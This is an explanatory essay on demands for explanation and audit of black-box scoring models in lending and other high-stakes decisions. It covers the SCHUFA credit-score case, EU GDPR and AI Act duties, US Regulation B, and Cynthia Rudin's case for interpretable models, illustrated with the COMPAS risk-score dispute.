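# Black-box AI and the demand for explanation and audit in high-stakes decisions

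## What is a black box, and what do explanation and audit mean?

Statistical models now help decide whether a bank lends, how a hospital treats a patient, and whether a drug factory releases a batch. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work, either because the model is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Lawmakers and regulators ask organisations to explain such decisions and to let outsiders check them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for serious decisions society should give up black boxes and use models that people can understand. Her opponents answer that a well-tested model can deserve trust even if nobody understands it.

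### A refused loan

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, illustrates the basic terms. In or before 2018, a lender turned down a woman whom court papers call OQ. It had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that tells banks, shops and phone companies how likely a person is to pay. SCHUFA produces a score, which forecasts the probability of some future behaviour, such as repaying a loan. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and bases the forecast on how members of that group behaved.

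OQ asked SCHUFA what it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) gives as 85.96, and described its method in broad terms. It would not tell her which facts went into the calculation or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have helped her either, because, as the German court that heard her appeal pointed out, a lender in this position has the score but not the missing information.

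That left OQ with a refusal and a score, but no one both able and willing to explain how they were connected. The CJEU held in December 2023 that a score which largely determines whether a company will sign a contract is itself an automated decision. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had still not decided how much SCHUFA had been required to explain to people, according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

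### Too complicated, or secret

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box. One is a function too complicated for a human to understand, and the other is a function its owner will not disclose. OQ may have faced either kind, since SCHUFA says it uses two scoring methods, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, which differ considerably in how easy they are to understand.

Logistic regression gives each fact about the applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts and turns the sum into a probability. If the facts are x₁ to xₙ and the weights b₀ to bₙ, the sum is s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A sum of about 1.81 would give OQ's 85.96 percent. If that figure is a probability of repayment, about one person in seven in her group did not pay. Anyone with the weights and a calculator could recompute her score and see which fact lowered it most. The consumer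 advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg describes an older SCHUFA procedure as a logistic regression, which the company developed in 2001 from some 6.7 million anonymised records. So even a formula that statistics students learn to fit can be a black box if its owner keeps the weights secret.

Gradient tree boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. A full printout of several hundred trees would give OQ everything she had asked for but help her very little, because disclosing a model ends its secrecy without making it less complicated.

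Whether a model is secret or merely complicated matters to outsiders who want to study it. Rudin points out that if a complicated model is public, they at least know its variables and form and can examine it piece by piece. If a model is secret, they may not even be able to run test cases on it. She also notes that competitors can easily reconstruct a very short secret formula from its outputs, which gives an owner who wants to keep the secret a reason to make the formula longer than necessary. Her main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company published it.

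### What SCHUFA could have given her

One remedy would have been an interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that people can follow how it reaches each output. SCHUFA has since built one, and introduced the new score in March 2026. The score is the sum of published points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. For instance, SCHUFA's table gives 264 points for a clean payment record and 100 for a past default that the person has since settled.

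Under the criterion for credit cards, SCHUFA explains, someone with no card gets 24 points. Someone with a brand-new first card gets none for six months, then 14, then 23 after a year, 59 after five years, 74 after ten and 81 after fifteen. An applicant can work out from these figures, without using a second model, that a first credit card will lower her score for more than a year before raising it.

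People can understand how a model works without accepting it, though. In spring 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new score in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One person with no debts and more than 300,000 euros at hand felt wronged by a score of 695 points. Another wanted to know what a flat had to do with anybody's finances. Others asked what had lowered their score and got only general remarks. Advisers picked out these striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are. But the person who asked about the flat was asking for a justification, which a table of points cannot supply.

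The other remedy would have been to keep the old model and explain it afterwards. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Such a method might have shown that two unpaid bills accounted for most of the gap between OQ's score and the average applicant's. This would be a feature attribution, which states how much each input contributed to the output (SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods). Or the method might have produced a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example that OQ would have got the loan if she had owed 5,000 euros less.

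Whether OQ should believe either statement depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed. Suppose that a scoring model uses only missed payments, and that people who miss payments also tend to move house a lot. A second formula that uses only house moves might reproduce most of the model's refusals. The explanation "You moved three times" would fit those decisions but be false about the model, and staying at one address for five years would not change the model's decision. Rudin makes the same point about criminal risk scores, where an explanation can predict what a model will do while relying on entirely different features.

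Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an account of this kind a rationalisation and contrast it with an "introspective" explanation, which comes from the same process that made the decision. They write that endlessly many explanations fit any one decision but only one matches the process behind it, and the recipient may be unable to tell which kind she has been given. They require an introspective explanation for tracing faults or checking compliance, but if a service robot surprises its user, they think a plausible story may work better than the true one. They also concede that a printout of every weight in a neural network would be as faithful as possible but useless to almost everybody. A good explanation therefore has to be both faithful and understandable, since it can be one without the other.

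None of these definitions quite covers the case where a company explains one model but also runs others, as SCHUFA does. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) summarises findings by reporters at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the company still runs further models beside its new score, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the charge of opacity, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported. By its own figures, though, only about a quarter of the companies that bought its old industry scores use the new one so far, and SCHUFA expects around half of its customers to do so by the end of 2026. The table of points accurately describes the new score, but it doesn't explain the score of an applicant whose bank uses a different one.

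### Checking the score

An applicant can receive a faithful, readable explanation of an unreliable score. Validation tests how well a model performs its intended task, whether or not anyone understands how it works. For the loan score, a tester could take everyone who scored near 86 percent some years ago and count how many paid. If the score is accurate, about 86 in 100 did. The tester would also check that people who paid had generally scored higher than people who did not. SCHUFA reports that independent experts have confirmed the scientific basis and the selectivity of its methods, and its competitor CRIF also has an external expert review its models. Even if OQ had fully trusted such assurances, she would not have learned from them why she was refused.

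An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its developers. When OQ complained, German data protection law required that the data behind a score be demonstrably relevant, that the method be scientifically recognised, and that addresses not be the only input. An auditor of the loan score would check the model against each of these criteria. Some of that work is validation, since the relevance of a piece of data depends partly on whether it improves the forecast. The rule about addresses needs a separate check, because a score could predict very well and still break it.

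In June 2020 the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to tell OQ more, because nothing showed that SCHUFA had breached these rules. SCHUFA says it has disclosed its methods to its supervisory authority. A model can evidently be a black box to the applicant but not to the regulator, if the company explains it only to the regulator.

### Who is asking

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI), reviews European legal requirements and identifies four audiences for explanations in them. All four are involved in a loan decision.

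The person affected wants to contest the decision or to get a better one next time. To contest it, OQ needed to know which entries had counted against her, since she believed that some were false. To get a better decision next time, she needed to know what to change, which depends on her circumstances. Rudin imagines an applicant who could qualify either by cutting her debts and saving more or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only the applicant can judge which is easier, and she may discover when she tries that she was wrong.

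The loan officer has the score and must decide, probably within minutes, how far to rely on it for this customer. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim for such users as appropriate trust, which in practice means relying on the model where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong. If the officer knows that OQ has just settled a disputed bill, it would help to learn whether the score already takes this into account. Otherwise the officer may count the settlement twice or not at all.

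Regulators and auditors care less about OQ than about everyone the system has scored. They ask whether the system complies with the law and treats groups of people fairly, and they want evidence that will withstand scrutiny. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that they often require rigorous documentation, which few applicants would want to read.

The developer is looking for faults. Suppose a phone company has been sending records with garbled dates, and the model gives all of that company's customers poor scores. The developer needs to trace the low scores to the garbled dates, and then learn how the model came to depend on that input. Sheh and Monteath treat the second step as a separate kind of explanation, one that goes back to the training data, and complained in 2018 that researchers had largely forgotten it. This kind of explanation helps a developer guess where else the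 same mistake will appear.

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) calls an explanation useless to anyone whose role it does not fit, which is a bit strong because the roles overlap. People affected by a system may also want to know whether it discriminates, as *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) observes, but they cannot learn this from the reason they were refused.

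The credit card criterion shows why explanation and audit cannot replace each other. "Your card is less than six months old" is a true and helpful reason, since the applicant can wait and reapply. But an auditor who read a thousand reasons as good as this would still not know whether the score leads to the rejection of a larger share of reliable young people than of reliable older ones. The table of points suggests that it might, since someone who takes out a first card at eighteen cannot have the full 81 points before thirty-three. In one complaint collected by vzbv, a 22-year-old objected to losing points for being at an early stage of life. To judge that objection, an auditor needs to know how often people with short histories default, which requires repayment records sorted by age. Yet a finding that the score is wrong equally often for young and old would not have helped OQ, who complained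 that her own file contained mistakes.

How much effort explanation and audit deserve depends on the stakes. Rudin limits her argument to decisions that deeply affect people's lives. European data protection law uses a similar test, based on whether an automated decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* puts the investigation of a serious accident at one end of the scale and a Netflix recommendation at the other. The release of a batch of medicine does not easily fit the legal test, because nobody has applied for anything or been refused. It is still a high-stakes decision, since a wrong release can injure many patients who will never hear that a model was involved.

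## What does the law require to be explained?

No single law sets out when an organisation must explain what its models decide. In the European Union, a refused borrower like OQ relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use AI systems, though lawmakers have postponed most of the relevant ones. An American borrower relies on a lending law from the 1970s. Banking, medical devices, machinery and medicines manufacturing have additional rules. The GDPR, the AI Act and the American lending law differ on who can demand an explanation, what it must contain and how faithful it must be, though none of them uses the word "faithfulness".

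### Decisions that no human makes

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive turned this into a general right, which later became Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online job application has a similar one. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article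 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards, although OQ would have needed one to contest her score.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement has to be more than "a token review", so a loan decision still falls under Article 22 if the officer accepts every score without examining it. Decisions fall outside it when an officer weighs the case or a doctor reads a model's risk estimate and then chooses the treatment. The release of a batch of medicine also falls outside, so Article 22 covers only some of the high-stakes decisions that Rudin has in mind.

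Credit bureaus could once argue that they too fell outside the duty to explain because, as SCHUFA claimed, their customers made the decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument in OQ's case, at least where the bank or landlord who receives a score "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo summarises the ruling. In those cases, the company that has the model must explain. The ruling does not help an applicant whose lender treats the score as one consideration among many, and she will rarely know how much weight it carried.

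Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently shut out drivers whose reviews stayed poor. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority objected to the automatic decisions and found that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed the fine.

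### What counts as meaningful information

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to ask later. In each case, the organisation must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them.

That phrase could mean a general description of how scoring works, which SCHUFA gave OQ, or the reasons for a particular result. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but the preamble is not binding and the articles do not mention that right. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

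The CJEU settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, saying that CK's credit standing was too low. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not. That decision was final, but CK still had to have it enforced, and the Administrative Court in Vienna was unsure what the agency had to disclose. It referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022.

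According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The aim is to let the person understand and challenge the decision. A general account of credit scoring would not do this, because it would be the same for every applicant.

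The court held that an algorithm on its own is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that handed over a printout of several hundred decision trees would fail in its duty, even though the printout would be perfectly faithful to the model. Publishing a model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient under Article 15, which makes the GDPR less useful to outside researchers than to applicants.

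The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose that OQ's score came from a logistic regression and that a lender wanted at least 90 percent. Her 85.96 percent corresponds to a sum of about 1.81, and 90 percent to about 2.20, so she was short by 0.39. If each unpaid bill lowered the sum by 0.4, she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. This simple subtraction doesn't work for a model made of hundreds of trees, but the company can remove one bill from her file and run the model again to see the new result. Either way the statement is true of the model, so a company can give this kind of explanation without understanding its own black box.

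Telling OQ about one change that would have got the loan would be an incomplete explanation, because several changes might each have done so and the company picks which one to report. The judgment also requires an account of how the company used the data, and any readable account of a complicated model must leave a lot out. The word "actually" in the judgment rules out a plausible account of a procedure the company didn't use. But the court set no test for how much a company may simplify before its account stops describing the principles it applied. Someone who receives a post hoc explanation has no obvious way to check whether it meets the standard.

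The court was more precise about trade secrets. A company that considers part of the information secret must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot avoid this weighing with a law that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA had refused OQ on this ground, so under the 2025 ruling it would at least have had to justify the refusal to an authority or court that could examine the model. The ruling does not guarantee that the applicant herself will see the weights.

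An Austrian court applied the judgment about three months later. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 the court ordered a credit agency to supply proper information within four weeks.

### Attempts to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The data protection authorities had treated the article as a ban that protected people without their having to object first. The Commission wanted to make it a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Its draft would also have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

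National governments seem to have dropped the idea early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, found that it appeared to be missing from the governments' first compromise text. A June draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, still lists amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR (*Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The Council announced its final position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary of that position in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22.

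The law cannot change until the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected one in February 2027. That date may be too early, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported on 7 December, in *Digital Omnibus*, that Parliament had paused its talks after a dispute inside its largest group. For now, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) apply as before.

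Since February 2026, by contrast, the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and has kept the stricter rule only for sensitive data such as health data.

### What the AI Act asks of builders and users

The AI Act starts from the system rather than the individual decision. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by other EU safety laws. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. For a credit score, the credit bureau would typically be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

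Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for public authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that check products before sale. Annex IV requires it to describe the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and how much the different parameters matter. It must also describe the training data, the system's limitations, and its accuracy for particular groups of people, and include signed and dated test reports.

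An auditor could learn a great deal from such a file, but OQ has no right to see it, and it would not contain the reason she was refused. The file has to describe the system as a whole accurately. The provider of a black box can meet this requirement because it can describe how it trained several hundred trees and how well they predict without being able to follow any one prediction. Small and mid-sized companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form, under amendments published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

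Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace risks and monitor the systems in use. For most systems, the Act does not list exactly which data the log must hold. An investigator could rerun OQ's case if the log held her inputs, the model version and the score, but not if it held only the time and the score.

Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. The transparency rule is the closest the Act comes to requiring an interpretable model, but "interpret" can be read in two ways. In the weaker sense, a loan officer can interpret a score of 86 percent if she knows that about 86 in 100 people with that score repay. In the stronger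 sense, she would also have to know which facts produced the score.

The detailed list in Article 13 fits the weaker sense better. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a system has no such ability, the provider seems to have nothing to describe. However, the general requirement comes first and has no such exception, so a regulator could still find a system insufficiently transparent if nobody can make sense of its output. A validated black box with clear instructions would probably pass on the weaker reading but could fail on the stronger one.

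Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the person supervising it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, and override or stop it. The supervisor must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. The reference to tools allows for post hoc methods such as SHAP, but the Act does not say how faithful to the model they have to be. Article 14 also requires that supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, which a convincing but false explanation could make worse.

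Regulators can sometimes demand more than the paperwork. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems on very large platforms. Exceptions include certain systems provided by financial institutions.

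### A right to explanation that may already apply

Article 86 is the only part of the Act that entitles the affected person to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

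Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took a real part. OQ's case would have fallen outside Article 22 but within Article 86 if her lender had weighed the score against other information. Where other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead. Article 86 does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are products or parts of products, which excludes much medical AI and almost all factory AI.

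Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, and it requires less than the CJEU required of Dun & Bradstreet. A bank could tell an applicant that her score counted for most of the decision, that it fell below the bank's limit, and that her short employment also counted against her. That could truthfully describe the bank's decision without describing how the model reached the score, which the bank may not know. OQ's lender, for example, was a deployer that had only the score.

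Most of the Act, including the duties for Annex III systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Articles 11 to 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for products.

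Lawmakers did not explicitly postpone Article 86. The amended Article 113, as published by the Future of Life Institute, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On that reading, a bank that uses a high-risk AI system to score credit already owes refused applicants an explanation.

The bank could reasonably reply, however, that Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and that Article 6, the rule that makes a credit score high-risk, has been postponed. If no score is legally high-risk until December 2027, nobody can use the right yet. The opposing argument is that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III, and that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they wanted to delay it. The amended text does not resolve this,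 but the bank's reading seems a little stronger, because a right that depends on a system being high-risk is hard to use before the rule defining high-risk systems applies.

Article 111 also helps the bank, because the Act applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private credit score could stay outside the Act as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Awkwardly, a bureau that replaces an old black box with an interpretable model after December 2027 would bring the new model under the Act, while a competitor that kept its black box would stay outside it.

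### Specific reasons for American borrowers

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit. The lender must state the reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, which is roughly the explanation OQ received.

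The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a standard form does not list the true reason, the lender must not tick the nearest one. It must name the true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

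This is the clearest demand for faithfulness in any of the three laws. In the earlier example, the model uses missed payments but the post hoc explanation cites house moves. The notice "You moved three times" would break the rule, no matter how well house moves predicted the model's refusals. But the notice can be very short, because the commentary says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CJEU, by contrast, requires an account of how a company used the data.

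Choosing the principal reasons takes some judgement even with a simple points score. The commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for the length of her credit history and 40 for her payment record. If people who just passed average 45 and 60, her history is 25 points short and her payment record 20, so the lender would list history first. If all applicants average 40 and 70, the gaps are 20 and 30, and the payment record would come first. Both answers describe the model correctly. An interpretable model makes this arithmetic easy to check, but checking it does not show which comparison an applicant should care about.

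The CFPB, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own method. In a note, the agency added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular did not forbid black boxes or post hoc methods, but it left the lender to prove that the reasons were right.

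The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the record kept by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the law but left in place the law, Regulation B and the commentary, which were the basis for the circular's main conclusion. Lenders still have to give reasons that match the factors they scored. Without the circular's explicit warning about post hoc methods, though, there is more room to argue over how closely an approximation must match the model.

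A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when new rules removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender lacked a sufficient business reason for it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) opposes the change but lists the notice of reasons among the parts the agency left unchanged. A lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the new rules.

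As a result, the notices are less useful for detecting discrimination. Courts and Congress had hoped that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. If a lender truthfully cites the age of a car as its reason for denying credit, and that factor mostly excludes members of one ethnic group, the applicant now needs evidence of intent to bring a claim under Regulation B. She may still have a claim under state law, or under federal housing law if the loan is a mortgage.

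### The duties compared

None of these duties requires an interpretable model. The American rule comes closest in practice, since it lets lenders use any model, but only if they can get accurate reasons for their decisions from it.

| Duty | Who must explain, and to whom | What the account must contain | Must it be faithful to the model? | When it applies | Interpretable model required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
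| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, to the person affected | No explanation as such, but human review and a chance to contest if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Does not arise | Now | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that decides, including some credit bureaus, to the person who asks | Which personal data it used and how, in understandable form | Yes, it must describe what the organisation "actually applied" | Now | No |
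| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider, to authorities and notified bodies | General logic, design, data, tests and limits | Yes for the system as a whole, with no account of single decisions | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider builds in logs for monitoring and tracing | Events during use | Logs record events, not reasons | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
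| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to deployer | Accuracy, risks and help with interpreting the output | Unclear for explanations of single outputs | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, though a strict reading could exclude some black boxes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, to the human supervisor | Means to understand limits, interpret outputs and intervene | The Act sets no standard for interpretation tools | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
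| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not clearly, since it concerns the decision more than the model | August 2026 by its wording, but perhaps no effect before December 2027 | No |
| US Regulation B | Lender, to the applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes, they must match the factors "actually considered or scored" | Now | No, but the lender must be able to give accurate reasons |

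## Why does Cynthia Rudin say to replace black boxes rather than explain them?

European and American law both let an organisation keep its black box if it can account for the decisions. Rudin objects that such accounts are often wrong, and that for most serious decisions the organisation didn't need a black box in the first place. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published her argument in 2019. She doesn't number its steps, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

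1. A post hoc explanation cannot match a black box on every possible input, because an explanation that did would make the black box unnecessary. (Logical.)
2. An explanation that does not fully match the model misleads people about some decisions, and they cannot tell which ones. (Empirical.)
3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation matches the model. (Logical, since it follows from the meaning of "interpretable".)
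4. For most high-stakes decisions, someone can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box. (Empirical.)
5. When the stakes are high, a flawed or overcomplicated model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one. (Partly empirical and partly a value judgement.)

Conclusion: organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

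Rudin's argument depends most on her claim about accuracy. If an interpretable model missed many more cancers than a black box, a hospital might reasonably accept imperfect explanations of the black box. If it missed no more, even a small risk that those explanations would mislead people would be a reason to switch to the interpretable model. Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she said one might exist.

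### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." She means explanations that use a second model to imitate the black box, and she is right about those. Suppose a bank sums up its several hundred decision trees in five rules. If the rules agree with the trees about every possible applicant, the bank can delete the trees and lend by the rules. If they disagree about any applicant, the rules explain that applicant's decision incorrectly.

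But many people who ask for an explanation want to know about one decision, and an account of one decision can be exact without being able to replace the model. Rudin gives an example in an appendix, in which a model refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. The full list would run to several pages, but an applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it would have led to her refusal whatever else her file contained. The explanation is completely faithful, yet the bank could not use it to decide about anyone who doesn't meet the condition.

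Rudin could reply that this reason comes from the model itself, not from a second model. But a counterfactual explanation can be exact even for a black box, as with OQ's unpaid bill. So her logical point rules out a short and perfect summary of a complicated model, but not true answers to particular questions.

### When does an explanation mislead?

Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. I think most banks would find that conclusion hasty, with some reason.

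A bank can run both its trees and the five rules that summarize them on every applicant, and withhold the rules when the two disagree. A poor summary also isn't evidence that the trees predict badly, which the bank would test by validating them.

Her stronger point concerns the other 90 percent of cases, where the rules and the trees give the same answer. They may do so using different information, as when a score is based on missed payments but the explanation cites house moves. Comparing the two models' answers for real applicants will not reveal this. An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a model relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

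How often real explanations mislead people is a question for experiments. Rudin's main example is a single case, the criminal risk score COMPAS.

### ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS

Northpointe, which trades as equivant, sells American courts COMPAS, software that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of being arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, which could not see the software's formula, obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given people in 2013 and 2014 and compared them with what those people did next.

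ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives two kinds of evidence for racial bias. First, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Second, a logistic regression predicted who got a medium or high score from race, age, sex, criminal record, current charge and later offences. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

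Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as a post hoc explanation that went wrong. ProPublica found that its own model depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race, age and criminal record are correlated in this data, so a model can use race as a stand-in for age or criminal record.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out what COMPAS computes. They plotted defendants' raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, so these lowest scores should form a straight line. Instead they form a curve that falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Rudin and her colleagues then subtracted the curve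 and tried to predict the rest of each score. Their best method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

The curve is good evidence that the guide misdescribes the formula, but the conclusion about race is less certain. COMPAS also uses answers about work, education and drug use, which the researchers did not have. Like ProPublica, they were explaining a black box from incomplete inputs, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

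They also misdescribed ProPublica's regression. In 2018 they wrote that it assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). In the journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), they wrote only that ProPublica had "assumed a specific form for age". This milder criticism has some merit, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, while their scores differ by about 0.7 on the reconstructed curve. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so part of the effect that the regression attributed to race may have been due to age. Without the formula, no one can tell how much.

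None of this affects the count of errors, which needs no assumption about how COMPAS works. Rudin and her colleagues answer that the count ignores age and criminal history, and that a model using only age would look just as unfair. Their argument is about what fairness means and does not disprove the difference in error rates. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias. Similar shares of black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended (63 and 59 percent).

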